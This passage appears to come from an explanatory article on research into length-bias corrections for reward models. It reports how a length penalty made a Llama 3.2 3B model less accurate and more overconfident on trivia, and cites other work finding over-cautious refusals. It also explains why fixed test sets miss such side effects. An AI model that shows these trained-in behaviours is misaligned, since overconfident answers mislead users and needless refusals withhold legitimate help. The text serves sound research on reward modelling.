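To demonstrate it, they trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with the Llama-based Skywork reward model and a penalty for length:

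reward = reward model's score − penalty × (tokens / 100)

The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At the highest penalty, cutting 34 tokens from an answer raised its reward by about 2.7 points.

They then tested the models on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each model had to give an answer and the probability that it was correct. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to check general ability.

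| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The penalty reduced length as intended, but with the highest penalty, the model got far fewer trivia questions right and was slightly more confident in its answers. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 43 points, compared with 24 without the penalty. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

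Training without the length penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it did so by discouraging hedges. Reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty lowers those scores further because hedges make answers longer.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the damage. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 4. The experiment measured stated probabilities and did not count hedges. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the penalty led to more refusals, or whether the reward came to depend more on confidence. Trivia accuracy varied widely across the four runs with the highest penalty, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52.

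The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and other combinations could have different side effects. Miao and colleagues (2025) used a similar penalty with other models and found over-cautious refusals. They didn't train a model without a penalty for comparison, so it isn't certain that the penalty caused the refusals. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the trivia experiment.

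### Why a fixed test misses the side effect

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers. A correction fitted to remove the effect of length on scores in such a set will pass a test for length on the same set. But during training the model writes new answers, and training favours the kinds that the corrected reward model scores highest. Those kinds may be rare in the test set or missing from it.

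The effect of pushing a model towards short answers depends on which features go together in its original answers. It will make the model more confident if its short answers also tend to be confident, and less accurate if its long answers tend to be more accurate. A test set written by other models doesn't show which features go together in this model's answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove the point with a simplified example in which a reward model wrongly rewards length and one other irrelevant feature. After the reward for length is removed, the change in any other quality of the trained model's answers is

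−(its correlation with length in the starting model's answers) / beta

where beta again sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. They then apply the same correction to four starting models:

| Length's correlation with the other irrelevant feature | Length's correlation with true quality | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Quality rises and the other feature stays the same |
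| 0.5 | −0.5 | Quality rises but the other feature changes |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Quality falls and the other feature changes |
| 0 | 0.5 | Quality falls and the other feature stays the same |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every score calculated from those answers is the same. Adding more test questions wouldn't help tell the cases apart, and neither would knowing the true quality of every test answer.

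The proof shows that a fixed test can't guarantee a good outcome, but such a test may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the performance of models optimised against that reward model. If the test answers come from the starting model, a developer can also estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to the answers that training would favour. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

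### What to measure instead

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model in use before declaring it fixed. A developer could briefly train a model with the corrected version, or use it to choose the best of many answers, then do the same with the uncorrected version. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether quality improved and whether other features changed. The researchers recommend always tracking length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest tracking hedging phrases and formatting too. Quality should be measured independently of the reward, since a judge with the same criteria could make the same mistakes.

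They recommend repeating the comparison with at least two unrelated starting models, because the same correction can help one and harm another. They also recommend reporting how much the reward model's scores vary before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling beta. In the earlier padding example, a bonus of 0.4 points raised the share of padded answers from 20% to 93%. With every score halved, the bonus would have raised the share only to about 65%.

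If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the full correction was probably too strong. If none does, length may have carried useful information that the correction removed. Singhal and colleagues may have run into this problem when they balanced their training data so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

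Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating or worsening another. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, although the evidence for two of those five comes from the new comparison of length corrections. Twelve reported better answers but didn't adequately measure side effects, and the other 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on answer quality. None of the 30 measured confidence after training.

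Some of the 30 methods may still work well. The standard of proof is demanding, since a developer can check only the side effects that someone thought to measure. But a basic check for hedging is easy. A developer who penalises length can count phrases such as "I'm not sure" before and after training, then see how many of the answers that no longer contain one are wrong.
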